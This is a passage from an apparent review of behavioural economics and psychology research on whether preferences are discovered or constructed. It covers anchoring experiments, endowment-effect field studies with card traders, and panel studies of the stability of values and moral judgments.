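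Isoni and colleagues think people have underlying preferences of some form, and they reject the idea that preferences are completely malleable. In their view, irrelevant prices can influence these preferences, and market discipline only partly restores them. That position fits the mixed evidence better than either pure account. It does not explain why Braga and colleagues saw so little shaping, although their participants' reactions to bad outcomes may have outweighed the effect of the price.

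### Arbitrary starting points and orderly answers

If a market price can influence a valuation, a number unconnected to any market might too. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and its effect on later estimates anchoring.

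Although the students' absolute valuations depended on chance, their relative valuations were sensible. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

Ariely and colleagues took this into an auction with 53 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who bid in groups of six to eight for payment to hear an unpleasant noise. The students first heard the noise for 30 seconds and said whether they would listen again for a stated sum, 10 cents in some groups and $1 in others. They then bid nine times, three times for each length of noise. On average they asked for:

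| Sum in the opening question | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.24 | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| $1 | $0.47 | $1.32 | $2.11 |

In both rows, payments are higher for longer noises. An economist given only one row could draw a plausible supply curve from it, with no sign that other groups had produced a very different one. Bids in the two sets of groups did not converge over the nine rounds, but bids within groups grew more alike in seven of the eight markets. Seeing the bids of others who had heard the same anchor seems to have reinforced people's arbitrary valuations.

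Their explanation is that a first answer becomes a precedent. Someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will agree to pay $25 for a better one without needing to know what wine is worth to her. To test this, they gave 44 students three different noises, each with its own anchor. One group's anchors were 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other group got them in reverse order. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three figures. The students who had started with 90 cents still asked for more than the other group, 63 cents compared with 45, although their most recent anchor was 10 cents.

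Another of the noise experiments gives the discovery view some support. Ariely and colleagues asked students to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The anchor had changed how much money the students demanded but had no detectable effect on the ranking. So their dislike of the noise may have been settled even though they had no settled idea of its dollar value. But in a further experiment in the paper, anchoring appeared even when people traded one unpleasant experience for another, with no money involved.

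### How well anchoring replicates

The size of these anchoring effects is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory. The original correlations between the anchor and the amount people would pay ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the new experiment, they were all close to zero for 78 students stating buying prices. For 79 stating selling prices, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was significant. The researchers also found no anchoring for lotteries. They used somewhat different goods and had a computer generate the anchors, and they accept that such changes might explain the difference in results. If so, anchoring depends heavily on details of procedure.

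Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, followed one of the original noise experiments as closely as they could, with 116 students in Bologna. In the original, people who saw an anchor of 50 cents asked for about 20 cents, or 50%, more than those who saw 10 cents. In Bologna the difference was 5.6 euro cents, or 29%, and was not significant. That result used bids capped at just over a euro, because the original analysis had also capped bids. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the cap.

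In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected that the Bologna results were "entirely consistent with the original" and that calling them a failed replication was a misdiagnosis. The figures partly support this objection. The confidence interval in Bologna ran from about −4 to 15 cents, and Maniadis and colleagues reconstruct the original one as roughly 11 to 29, although the raw data are lost. An effect of 11 to 15 cents would therefore fit both studies, while an effect of zero would fit only the Bologna study. Maniadis and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one small experiment.

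Other experiments on anchored valuations have also had mixed results, and many found smaller effects than the original, so it is unsafe to claim that an arbitrary number can triple what people will pay for ordinary goods. But shaping in markets does not depend on strong anchors. In Tufano's experiment, prices in different markets diverged even though the anchors had no effect.

### Agreement within a single group

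Tastes for bitter drinks vary, so people who have each discovered their own value for one should end up making steady bids that still differ. Their bids should draw together only to the extent that mistakes had spread them out. An experimenter who reports that a group's bids converged therefore needs to say whether each person's bids settled or the whole group settled on one figure. The second result could just as easily be a reason to suspect shaping.

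Even if each person's bids settle at a different level, an experimenter cannot tell from a single group whether they would have settled at the same levels after different prices. She needs several randomly assigned groups, each started at a different price that she has chosen. If the groups' bids converge, the starting price did not determine where they ended up, and discovery becomes a good explanation. Another possibility is that everyone learned the same way of playing the auction.

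An experimenter could move people from a market with a low price to one with a high price. If their bids rise toward the new price, they had not discovered a fixed value in the old market. If their bids don't change, they may have discovered one, or they may be keeping to a precedent they set in their first round, as Ariely and colleagues would expect. People who have traded for years, such as regulars at sports-card shows, have seen many prices set by different groups, so no single price is likely to explain how they trade.

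## Field experiments with experienced traders

If Plott is right, people who have spent years trading should show fewer anomalies than beginners. The economist John List (2003) tested this at a sports-card show and reported the results in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* He looked for the endowment effect, people's tendency to keep a good merely because they have received it. Participants only had to say whether they would swap one object for another, so they could not adjust bids or move their answers towards a market price.

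### Swapping souvenirs

List randomly gave each of 148 people one of two sports souvenirs and then offered to exchange it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should have accepted, whatever share of people preferred each souvenir. For example, if 70% prefer souvenir A, then 30% of those who receive A should swap and 70% of those who receive B should, which averages to 50%.

| Group | People | Swapped |
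|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 74 | about 45% |
| Non-dealers who made six or more trades a month | 30 | 46.7% (14 people) |
| Non-dealers who made fewer trades | 44 | 6.8% (3 people) |

Of the 30 experienced non-dealers, 14 swapped, one short of half. With a sample this small, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%, so they may still have had a moderate endowment effect. But the gap between their rate and the beginners' is much too large to be chance.

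Whether trading caused the gap is less clear. In *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”*, Engelmann and Hollard (2009) point out that people who don't mind parting with their possessions may trade more, both at card shows and in experiments, without having learned anything from trading.

List tried to deal with this problem in two ways. One was to test some of the same people again about a year later and compare each person's two results. Those who had started trading more often also tended to become more willing to swap. This rules out the explanation that willing traders had always been that way, but not the possibility that a change of attitude during the year made someone keener both to visit card shows and to accept List's offer.

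List also had people take part in four trading sessions a week apart, so the amount of practice they got depended on his schedule rather than their own enthusiasm. The endowment effect shrank over the four weeks but did not disappear, and he concluded that "useful cognitive capital builds up slowly".

He also ran auctions, in which people named prices instead of accepting or refusing a swap. The gap between selling and buying prices was much smaller among dealers than among non-dealers, so the difference between the groups does not depend on the swapping procedure. But dealers had still chosen to become dealers, so the difference may not be due to their experience.

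### Giving beginners experience at random

In a later paper that reuses the title *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) concedes that his earlier attempts to separate learning from selection relied on modelling assumptions. So he returned to the card market and gave people market experience himself. At a show in a Chicago suburb in September 2007, he recruited 60 visitors who made no trades in a typical month and agreed to come back. Each received a souvenir and an offer to swap it.

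List then gave half of them a parting gift of cards and memorabilia worth about $25. He had asked dealers at the show what would interest them, so that the recipients would find people to trade with. Each trade also earned the recipient a ticket in a $500 lottery. The other half got neither the gift nor the tickets. List switched between the two treatments every hour, so a visitor's group depended on when she reached his table.

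He repeated the swapping test with new goods in December and again in February:

| | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10.0% (3 of 30) | 34.5% (10 of 29) | 55.2% (16 of 29) |
| Not encouraged | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 10.7% (3 of 28) | 20.7% (6 of 29) |

The groups started out almost equal, and by February the difference between them was statistically significant. Two people dropped out, and a third missed the December test. List checked that his results would hold even if these three had behaved in the way least favourable to his conclusion.

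This is much better evidence that trading itself changes behaviour than the comparison between dealers and visitors. It is less clear why trading has this effect. List notes that the people he had paid to trade for months may have thought it appropriate to trade in his experiment too, and that his samples were small enough for chance to matter. He also worries that the encouraged group traded too much in February, but it made only one or two swaps more than half of 29, which needs no special explanation.

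A swap rate of 50% is also weak evidence that people have settled preferences, because about half would swap if nobody had a preference and everyone tossed a coin. The test can show that owning a souvenir no longer makes people keep it, but not that they know which souvenir they want. To test that, an experimenter would have to offer the same people the same pair again, vary which souvenir they started with, and see whether each person ended up with the same one as before. List's experiment used new goods each time, so it couldn't make this comparison.

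### Mugs, chocolate and the selling side

To test whether regulars at card shows had learned only about cards, List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, gave mugs and chocolate bars to more than 375 people from the same kind of market. Ordinary people tend to keep whichever of these they are given, as 89% of mug recipients and 90% of chocolate bar recipients did in a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch. But in List's experiment, people with intense experience of trading cards behaved largely as standard theory predicts. List calls this "transference of behavior" from one domain to another.

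Engelmann and Hollard report that only people who made 11 or more card trades a month showed a weaker endowment effect for mugs and chocolate. They find it surprising that such a simple choice should take so much practice, and they find it even harder to see how trading sports cards could teach someone whether she prefers a mug to chocolate.

In an earlier version of the paper, which covered nearly 500 people, List found that people learned mainly about selling. Experienced traders were more willing than beginners to part with what they had. In other work from 2004, he found that experienced people asked about $17 less than beginners to give up a good, but offered only $2 to $4 more to get one. If people were discovering how much they liked the good, it is not obvious why their selling prices would change so much more than their buying prices. Someone who finds out that a souvenir is worth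 less to her than she thought should lower her buying price as well.

One explanation, which List favours, is that people overestimate how much it will hurt to lose something, and selling teaches them that it doesn't hurt very much. They would then be discovering something about themselves, though it would be about how it feels to give things up rather than about mugs. Practice at selling would matter more than practice at buying because, as Engelmann and Hollard observe, most people buy things every day but hardly ever sell anything.

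List goes further and suggests using the two corrections to estimate what a good is really worth to a beginner. With a fall of $17 in the selling price and a rise of $3 in the buying price, his formula is

true value = (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price) / 20

Suppose a beginner would pay $5 for a souvenir but wants $25 to give it up. The formula gives (85 + 75) / 20, or $8, so it predicts that experience would raise her buying price by $3 and lower her selling price by $17. List stresses that much more research is needed before anyone adopts such a method. The method also depends on the experienced prices being the true ones. If experience changed what people wanted, or taught them dealers' habits, $8 would be a good prediction of the price she would eventually state, but it would not be what the souvenir is worth to her now.

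### Forcing people to trade

Engelmann and Hollard, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2010 under another title, distinguish two kinds of doubt that could stop someone from swapping one object for another. Choice uncertainty is doubt about which object is better or which the person would like more. Trade uncertainty is doubt about the exchange itself. Someone may suspect a trick, fear offending whoever gave them the object, or think a small gain isn't worth the bother. Experimenters usually pick two goods of about equal value, so even a slight doubt of either kind can make people keep what they have.

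Their experiment varied how much people learned about trading while giving everyone the same chance to learn about the goods. The 74 participants, mainly economics students in Martinique, took part in three five-minute rounds. In each round, every participant received one of two goods and could look for a partner who had the other. The goods were coffee and rice in the first round, crisps and cola in the second, and a notepad and a pen in the third.

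In the free-trade sessions, students kept whatever they held at the end of a round. In the forced-trade sessions, students still holding the kind of good they had started with had to give it back, so they could take something home only by swapping. In the later rounds, the experimenters handed out more of one good than the other, so some students could not find a partner, which put pressure on people to trade quickly.

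Afterwards, each student received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper for filling in a survey. An experimenter in another room then offered to exchange it for the other item. This part was the same for everyone:

| | Received paper and swapped | Received DVD and swapped | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| After free trade | 5 of 20 | 7 of 18 | 31.9% |
| After forced trade | 11 of 20 | 6 of 16 | 46.3% |

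The endowment effect was statistically significant after free trade (p = 0.047) but not after forced trade (p = 0.741). Students in both groups had seen the same goods for the same length of time and had not handled DVDs or paper in the earlier rounds, so the forced traders are unlikely to have learned more about whether they liked DVDs. They had more reason to learn that trading with people is safe and can leave them better off.

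Engelmann and Hollard believe that people learn this lesson slowly in a free market because they avoid the trades that would teach it. Someone who dreads trading will still swap for a thing she badly wants, but she may not notice that the risk she feared was small. When she only slightly prefers the other good, she keeps what she has and learns nothing. Some players in Delaney and colleagues' fruit game also failed to learn, because they never bought the fruits they underrated.

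The free-trade sessions fit this account, although the samples are tiny. Three of the ten students who had traded two or three times in the earlier rounds swapped at the end, as did three of the ten who had never traded.

The main result is also less certain than the two p-values suggest. A significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. When Engelmann and Hollard tested the difference directly, it was just short of significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.054). Their tests also treat the students as independent, but the students had haggled with one another for three rounds, so one persuasive trader could have influenced a whole session. List found that people at card shows needed much more experience than these students. He suggests that a laboratory task may draw so much attention to one factor that its effect looks larger than it would elsewhere.

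### What a defender of discovery can answer

The obvious objection is that after three rounds in which they lost their goods unless they swapped, students may have assumed the experimenters wanted them to swap again. Engelmann and Hollard accept that this is possible but argue that it supports their main point. If students swapped to please the experimenters, their decisions still depended on something other than whether they preferred paper or DVDs.

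A better reply is that, in Plott's view, people can make mistakes even when they already know what they like. They may know that they prefer chocolate to a mug but fail to act on it because they distrust the exchange. Practice removes the distrust, and they then act on the preference they had all along. Plott's experiments with Kathryn Zeiler provide evidence for this. The gap between buying and selling prices disappeared when participants had enough training in the pricing procedure, and the reluctance to swap depended heavily on details such as how the experimenter handed over the good.

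This reply defends the claim that preferences exist before anyone asks about them, but accepting it means giving up some of the evidence that experience reveals them. If the students already knew what they wanted, trading taught them nothing about their tastes, and an experienced trader knows her own likes no better than a beginner does and is only better at getting what she likes. If the students did not know what they wanted, they could not have learned it from three rounds of swapping coffee and notepads.

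The swaps also don't show that the students had a preference between the two goods. After forced trade, 15 of the 36 went home with the paper and 21 with the DVD. Students choosing at random could easily have produced that split, though students with firm and opposite tastes could have produced it too.

Engelmann and Hollard suggest that traders may be discovering "their preferences regarding trade itself", such as how much risk they are willing to take in an exchange. This keeps Plott's term "discovered" but makes his hypothesis much narrower. An economist who wants to know how much people value a mug or a wetland learns little from the fact that they have become comfortable with trading.

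Defenders of discovered preferences can make a stronger case with the souvenirs in List's original experiment than with mugs. The souvenirs were unusual, and a regular at card shows would have a better idea than a beginner of how they compare. Engelmann and Hollard agree that choice uncertainty could explain those results. But a dealer may compare two souvenirs by asking which would sell for more. If so, years of trading have taught her other people's preferences, and she can swap consistently without caring for either item. List tried to avoid this problem in his later experiment by choosing goods that people would keep for themselves.

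### Professional traders and the Allais paradox

Experience does less for choices about risk. List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, compared students with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, who take financial risks for a living. Both groups faced a version of the Allais paradox, the pattern of choices that violates the independence axiom. *The quantum foundations of utility and value* lists the gambles:

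| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $7 for certain | 75% chance of $7, 20% chance of $10, 5% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 25% chance of $7, otherwise nothing | 20% chance of $10, otherwise nothing |

In this version, unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck's, both gambles in the first choice contain a 75% chance of $7, and the second choice replaces it in both with a 75% chance of nothing. With u(0) set at zero, someone who takes the certain $7 must have

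u(7) > 0.75 × u(7) + 0.2 × u(10)

Taking 0.75 × u(7) from both sides leaves

0.25 × u(7) > 0.2 × u(10)

This says that she should also choose A the second time. Switching to B contradicts expected utility theory.

Some people in both groups made choices of the Allais kind, but List and Haigh found that the pattern was less common among the traders. Trading experience may have helped. People who see through such gambles may also be more likely to become traders and stay in the job, and nobody assigned traders to their profession at random. Either way, some traders still showed the anomaly after a career spent taking risks. Al-Ubaydli and List (2016), in *Field Experiments in Markets*, a review of field experiments, were right to conclude that "many" anomalies, rather than all, disappear when traders are experienced.

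Defenders of independence could say that the traders had practised a different task. A futures trader rarely chooses between two gambles with known odds and small prizes, and she seldom finds out what a single decision was worth. But if practice helps only with tasks very similar to those people have practised, it can't do much to justify treating people in general as if they obeyed the theory.

### The same shoppers in a laboratory task and a supermarket

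To see how far consistency extends, researchers need to observe the same people making quite different decisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. They then invited the same customers to make 22 decisions about risk. In each decision, the customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts that converted tokens into cash at different rates. Only one account paid out, and each had an even chance of being that one.

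Both sets of data allow the same test of whether a person's choices fit one fixed ranking. Suppose meat costs 2 a kilo in January and vegetables cost 1, and a shopper buys three kilos of meat and one of vegetables. In June the prices are reversed, and she buys one kilo of meat and three of vegetables. She spends 7 each time, though the other basket would have cost only 5. Her January purchase therefore suggests she prefers the January basket, and her June purchase suggests the opposite. If she always likes having more food, no fixed ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

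Chen and colleagues score each person by how far her budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. The shopper in the example scores 5/7, or about 0.71, because with her budgets cut to that fraction she could no longer have afforded the other basket with money to spare. A score of 1 means that the person never contradicted herself.

| | Token decisions | Supermarket purchases |
|---|---|---|
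| Average score | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no contradictions | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| People whose choices clearly differed from random ones | 77.1% | 22.7% |

The average scores in the two settings were almost identical, but the correlation between individual shoppers' scores in one setting and the other was close to zero. The correlation was also close to zero with three other measures of consistency.

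Some of this is a measurement problem. Chen and colleagues had to infer each shopper's monthly prices and budgets from her purchases. People may also reasonably want different food at different times, and the shoppers' preferences did seem to differ between spring and winter, and between meal times and other hours. The supermarket scores were also an unreliable measure of the person, since the correlations between scores from one pair of years and scores from another were only 0.11 to 0.19.

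A noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything. A rough estimate uses 0.15 as the reliability of the supermarket score and 0.41 as that of the laboratory score. The 0.41 is the correlation between people's consistency in the token task and their consistency when dividing money with a stranger. Even if the supermarket and laboratory scores reflected exactly the same underlying ability, the observed correlation would be about √(0.15 × 0.41), or 0.25. With 1,055 people, the researchers would easily have detected that, so a single general ability is very unlikely, but they could have missed a weaker connection.

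Consistency carried over better between tasks in the experiment. Another 302 customers divided tokens between risky accounts, money between themselves and a stranger, and a food budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their consistency scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. The tasks looked much alike, and people seem to have used the same rules of thumb in them. Of those who chose roughly equal splits in the risk task when the two rates were similar, 45% also did so when dividing money with the stranger, compared with 20% of everyone else. Someone who follows a rule such as "split it down the middle" can choose consistently in both tasks without learning anything about how she feels about risk or strangers.

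The supermarket data give Plott some support. Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, scoring about 0.024 higher for every ten extra shopping days a month. This is a sizeable difference, since the average shopper was only 0.054 short of a perfect score. Frequent shoppers were not significantly more consistent in the token task. Chen and colleagues connect the finding with List's experienced traders and suggest that shoppers can learn from experience. However, customers chose how often to shop, so experience may not explain the difference, and a monthly average based on many visits is probably less erratic than one based on a few.

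People's choices also became more consistent during the token task, with consistency scores rising from 0.967 in the first 11 rounds to 0.981 in the last 11. But the preferences that best fitted the two halves were different, so people were not just making fewer errors in following the same preferences. They may have been discovering how they felt about risk, or settling on a rule.

### What carries over

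Experience trading cards helped people swap mugs, and forced trade in coffee and notepads helped students swap DVDs. In both cases the goods changed but the procedure stayed much the same. The token task differed from supermarket shopping in both goods and procedure, and the most practised shoppers had no clear advantage in it.

This pattern fits better with people mainly learning how to handle a kind of decision than with their mainly learning their tastes, because you can't tell much about a person's taste for one thing from their taste for another. A woman who has learned over many years which cards she likes is no better prepared to choose between a mug and chocolate. So the more widely the benefits of experience spread, the less likely it is that people gained them by discovering what they want.

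Consistent choices about one thing are therefore a poor guide to whether someone has settled preferences about another. She will probably handle a new decision competently if it takes the same form, but she may still have to work out which option she prefers. If it takes a different form, her record isn't even evidence that she will be consistent. The customers in Chen and colleagues' study had plenty of practice at weighing meat against vegetables, having shopped for food on about 12 days a month for two years, but the researchers could infer almost nothing from this about how they would choose between gambles.

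## Panel studies: how stable values and moral judgments are over years

Shoppers who were consistent about food were not especially consistent about gambles, but priorities, which are broader than skills, might carry over from one decision to another. A woman who cares more about safety than excitement could apply that priority when she chooses a job, judges speed limits or considers gambling. Psychologists call such priorities values. To test how long values last, they use panel studies, questioning the same people again after months or years.

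### Schwartz's basic values

Most of these studies use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He distinguishes ten basic values, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Basic values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (care for people close to one), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) |

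Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone who gives high priority to stimulation will usually give low priority to security.

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) describe the two questionnaires that Schwartz and his colleagues developed. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms, such as "social order", from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is less abstract, people read descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman to whom success is very important, and say how much each one resembles them.

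Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. If a woman gives security a 6 and her average is 5, her score for security is +1. The scores therefore show relative priorities and add up to zero. When one rises, at least one other must fall, even if she cares about that other value as much as before.

### Different kinds of stability

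Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another. Researchers measure it by correlating people's scores for a value on two occasions. If everyone's security score rose by one point, the correlation would be 1 even though the average had changed. If half the people moved up and the other half moved down by the same amount, the ranking would change but the average would not.

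Both measures describe a group. To find out whether one person still ranks security above stimulation, researchers correlate her rankings of the values from two dates. They call this correlation profile stability.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020. The average importance of hedonism did not change significantly in any generation. Yet the correlation between people's hedonism scores at the start and at the end was only 0.43, so the steady average hid a lot of individual change or measurement noise. Each person's value profile, meaning the relative importance they gave to different values, had an average correlation of 0.61 with their profile 12 years earlier. For a quarter of people the correlation was below 0.47, and a few had almost reversed their order of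 priorities.

Profile correlations also overstate how stable people's own priorities are, because nearly everyone in the Netherlands puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A woman who gave typical Dutch answers in both years would have a very stable profile even if she had no lasting priorities that set her apart. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid to late adolescence* (2026) separates shared priorities from distinctive ones for 465 teenagers over three years. The average stability was 0.66 for their whole profiles and 0.45 for the part that distinguished each teenager from the others.

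### What the panels found

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, at intervals of four years. During the pandemic, *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* measured the four groups of values twice. Smallenbroek and colleagues also cite an Australian study by Anat Bardi and others, with two years between its measurements. The correlations vary widely:

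| Study | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Mid to late adolescence* | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues | first 4 years | 0.69 on average |
| Vecchione and colleagues | next 4 years | 0.77 on average |
| Bardi and others, Australia | 2 years | 0.26 (power) to 0.58 (self-direction) |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
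| Leijen and colleagues | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Italian pandemic study | two waves | 0.71 to 0.78, depending on the group of values |

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. They call people's priorities "highly stable", except for women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer (2019), in *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, reviewed 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even among people going through potentially life-changing transitions.

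Some of the variation in the table comes from the questionnaires. The Dutch panel used an older list of values, so Leijen and colleagues had to measure power and stimulation with one item each ("social recognition" and "an exciting life"). Single-item scores are noisier than scores based on several items, such as the four broad groups the Italian researchers used. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, later checked how well the Dutch list fits Schwartz's theory. They obtained sound measures of eight of his ten values, but not of power or tradition. The finding that power was the least stable value in the Dutch panel therefore deserves little weight.

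The Dutch sample may also make people look more stable than they are. Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered all seven surveys, or 24% of those who answered in 2008. People who stay in a panel for 12 years probably have more settled lives than people who drop out.

Average priorities changed slowly, and mostly among the young. In Vecchione and colleagues' sample, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important over the eight years, and achievement became less important. In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues' model implies that stimulation fell by about half a point over 12 years for a typical Millennial woman without higher education, and by less than a fifth of a point for a similar Baby Boomer. Schuster and colleagues report that such changes are usually small and rarely match what theory predicts.

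### Separating error from change with three waves

A correlation of 0.60 between two surveys could mean that people's values changed a good deal, or that nobody's values changed and the questionnaire measures them badly. Researchers can't tell which from two surveys, but they can from three, because real change accumulates over time and random error does not.

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between the first and second waves, 0.60 between the second and third, and 0.55 between the first and third. Write ρ for the reliability of the questionnaire, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Write s₁₂ for the correlation between people's true values in waves 1 and 2, and s₂₃ for waves 2 and 3. Error reduces every observed correlation by the same factor, so

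r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.55 = 0.65

The corrected stability from the first wave to the third is 0.55 / 0.65, or 0.84 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Most of the gap between the observed correlation and a perfect one was therefore measurement error.

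The Dutch panel suggests something similar even without the calculation. People's scores correlated at about 0.54 across one year and 0.53 across three. If real change were the main reason these correlations are low, the three-year figure should be much lower than the one-year figure. Extending the calculation to all seven Dutch waves, using averages across the nine values, gives a reliability of about 0.55 and a corrected 12-year stability of about 0.80. These estimates are rough because averaging hides differences between values.

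#### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the questionnaire is equally reliable in every wave. This could easily be false for teenagers, who may understand the questions better as they grow up. It also assumes that errors in one wave are unrelated to errors in another. Someone who always takes "wisdom" to mean "cleverness" makes the same error in every wave, so her misreading is counted as part of a stable value. If people remember their last answer and repeat it, but have forgotten it two waves later, the correlations between neighbouring waves will be too high, and the calculation will overstate reliability and understate stability.

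Another assumption is that the first wave is related to the third only through the second. A woman who cares more about security during a recession and then returns to her old priorities does not fit this assumption. The calculation will tend to treat her temporary change as error, even though it was real.

The definition of "error" matters for the dispute about constructed preferences, because it covers everything in an answer that doesn't last until the next wave. That includes ticking the wrong box, but also whatever was on a person's mind that day, which is what Slovic thinks people build their answers from. The figure of 0.84 describes only the lasting part of people's answers. The answers themselves correlate at only 0.55, and anyone who has to act on a single answer is relying on the error as well as the lasting part.

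### Settled dispositions and lasting updating

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses three waves of panel data to compare two theories of how attitudes change. In the settled dispositions model, people acquire a baseline early in life, and their answers depart from it only temporarily. In the active updating model, people revise their views when they learn something new, and the revision lasts.

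Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 2 out of 5 in the first wave of a survey and 4 in the second. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best prediction of her third answer gives them equal weight. If she has changed her mind for good, the second answer should get more weight. Researchers can therefore look for lasting change by predicting everyone's third answer from the first two and comparing the weights.

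The same weights follow from the correlations in the three-wave calculation. In every row below, the correlation between neighbouring waves is 0.60:

| First-to-third correlation | Reliability | Corrected first-to-third stability | Weight of first answer | Weight of second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.60 |

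The top row shows purely settled dispositions with a lot of noise, and the bottom row shows lasting change with no noise. A researcher with only two waves would see 0.60 in both cases. The middle row is a mixture of the two, closer to the top row.

Kiley and Vaisey applied their test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel member three times between 2006 and 2014. They describe the pattern as complex, but more consistent with settled dispositions than with active updating. Most of the change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also more common in public behaviour and in beliefs about high-profile issues than in private attitudes.

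This gives Plott's first claim some support, because people seem to bring something lasting to the interview. But people can have a settled disposition without having a settled answer. A person whose answers keep returning to the same level may hold a durable opinion, or she may assemble a new answer each time from the same stock of considerations. In the dissertation *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley set out to measure how common each case is, using 544 questions from ten panels.

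Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that researchers have found little lasting change because their panels were short. Few people divorce, migrate or have a child during four years of interviews. Longer studies have found changes after such transitions, and Lersch uses six long-running panels to develop a model that allows for both early imprinting and later adaptation. The findings from short and long panels are compatible, since most people could have settled attitudes in most years and still change them a few times in their lives.

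### Moral judgments after a week

Values are abstract, but an overseer usually has to judge a particular case. Psychologists often study such judgments with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. A utilitarian answer favours the best overall outcome.

In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who give more utilitarian answers than others do so again later. They compared 122 adults' judgments in two survey sessions, and used further samples of 130 and 327 people to test whether the differences between individuals held in a different context. These differences were fairly robust. This is evidence of rank-order stability in people's overall utilitarian tendency, though they could still change their verdicts on particular dilemmas.

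In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to rate whether someone should act in a series of dilemmas, then asked them again six to eight days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and in 14% of cases a person made a judgment in one wave that she didn't make in the other. They tested three explanations for the instability and found no evidence for any.

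A week is too short for a person's moral outlook to change much, so most of these changes were probably not lasting revisions. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found that people's reasons did not easily explain why their judgments had changed. If they had discovered that they were wrong about a dilemma, they should usually have been able to say what they had overlooked.

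People's moral judgments seem to be less stable when the decision is difficult. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated moral scenarios and found that people changed their answers to the controversial ones about 10% to 18% of the time. They changed more often when they took longer to answer and found the decision harder. We would expect this if the constructive view is right, but also if people have fixed preferences that only slightly favor one side, because a small error is enough to reverse a close decision.

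Rehren found that people's judgments about strange moral dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to items from two questionnaires about general moral concerns. So making a moral question more general does not by itself make the answer more stable.

### Risk: general measures and single tasks

Research on risk seems to lead to a different answer. Researchers measure people's willingness to take risks in three main ways. In propensity measures, people describe themselves; in frequency measures, they report how often they do risky things; and in behavioural measures, they make choices in a task, for example between gambles.

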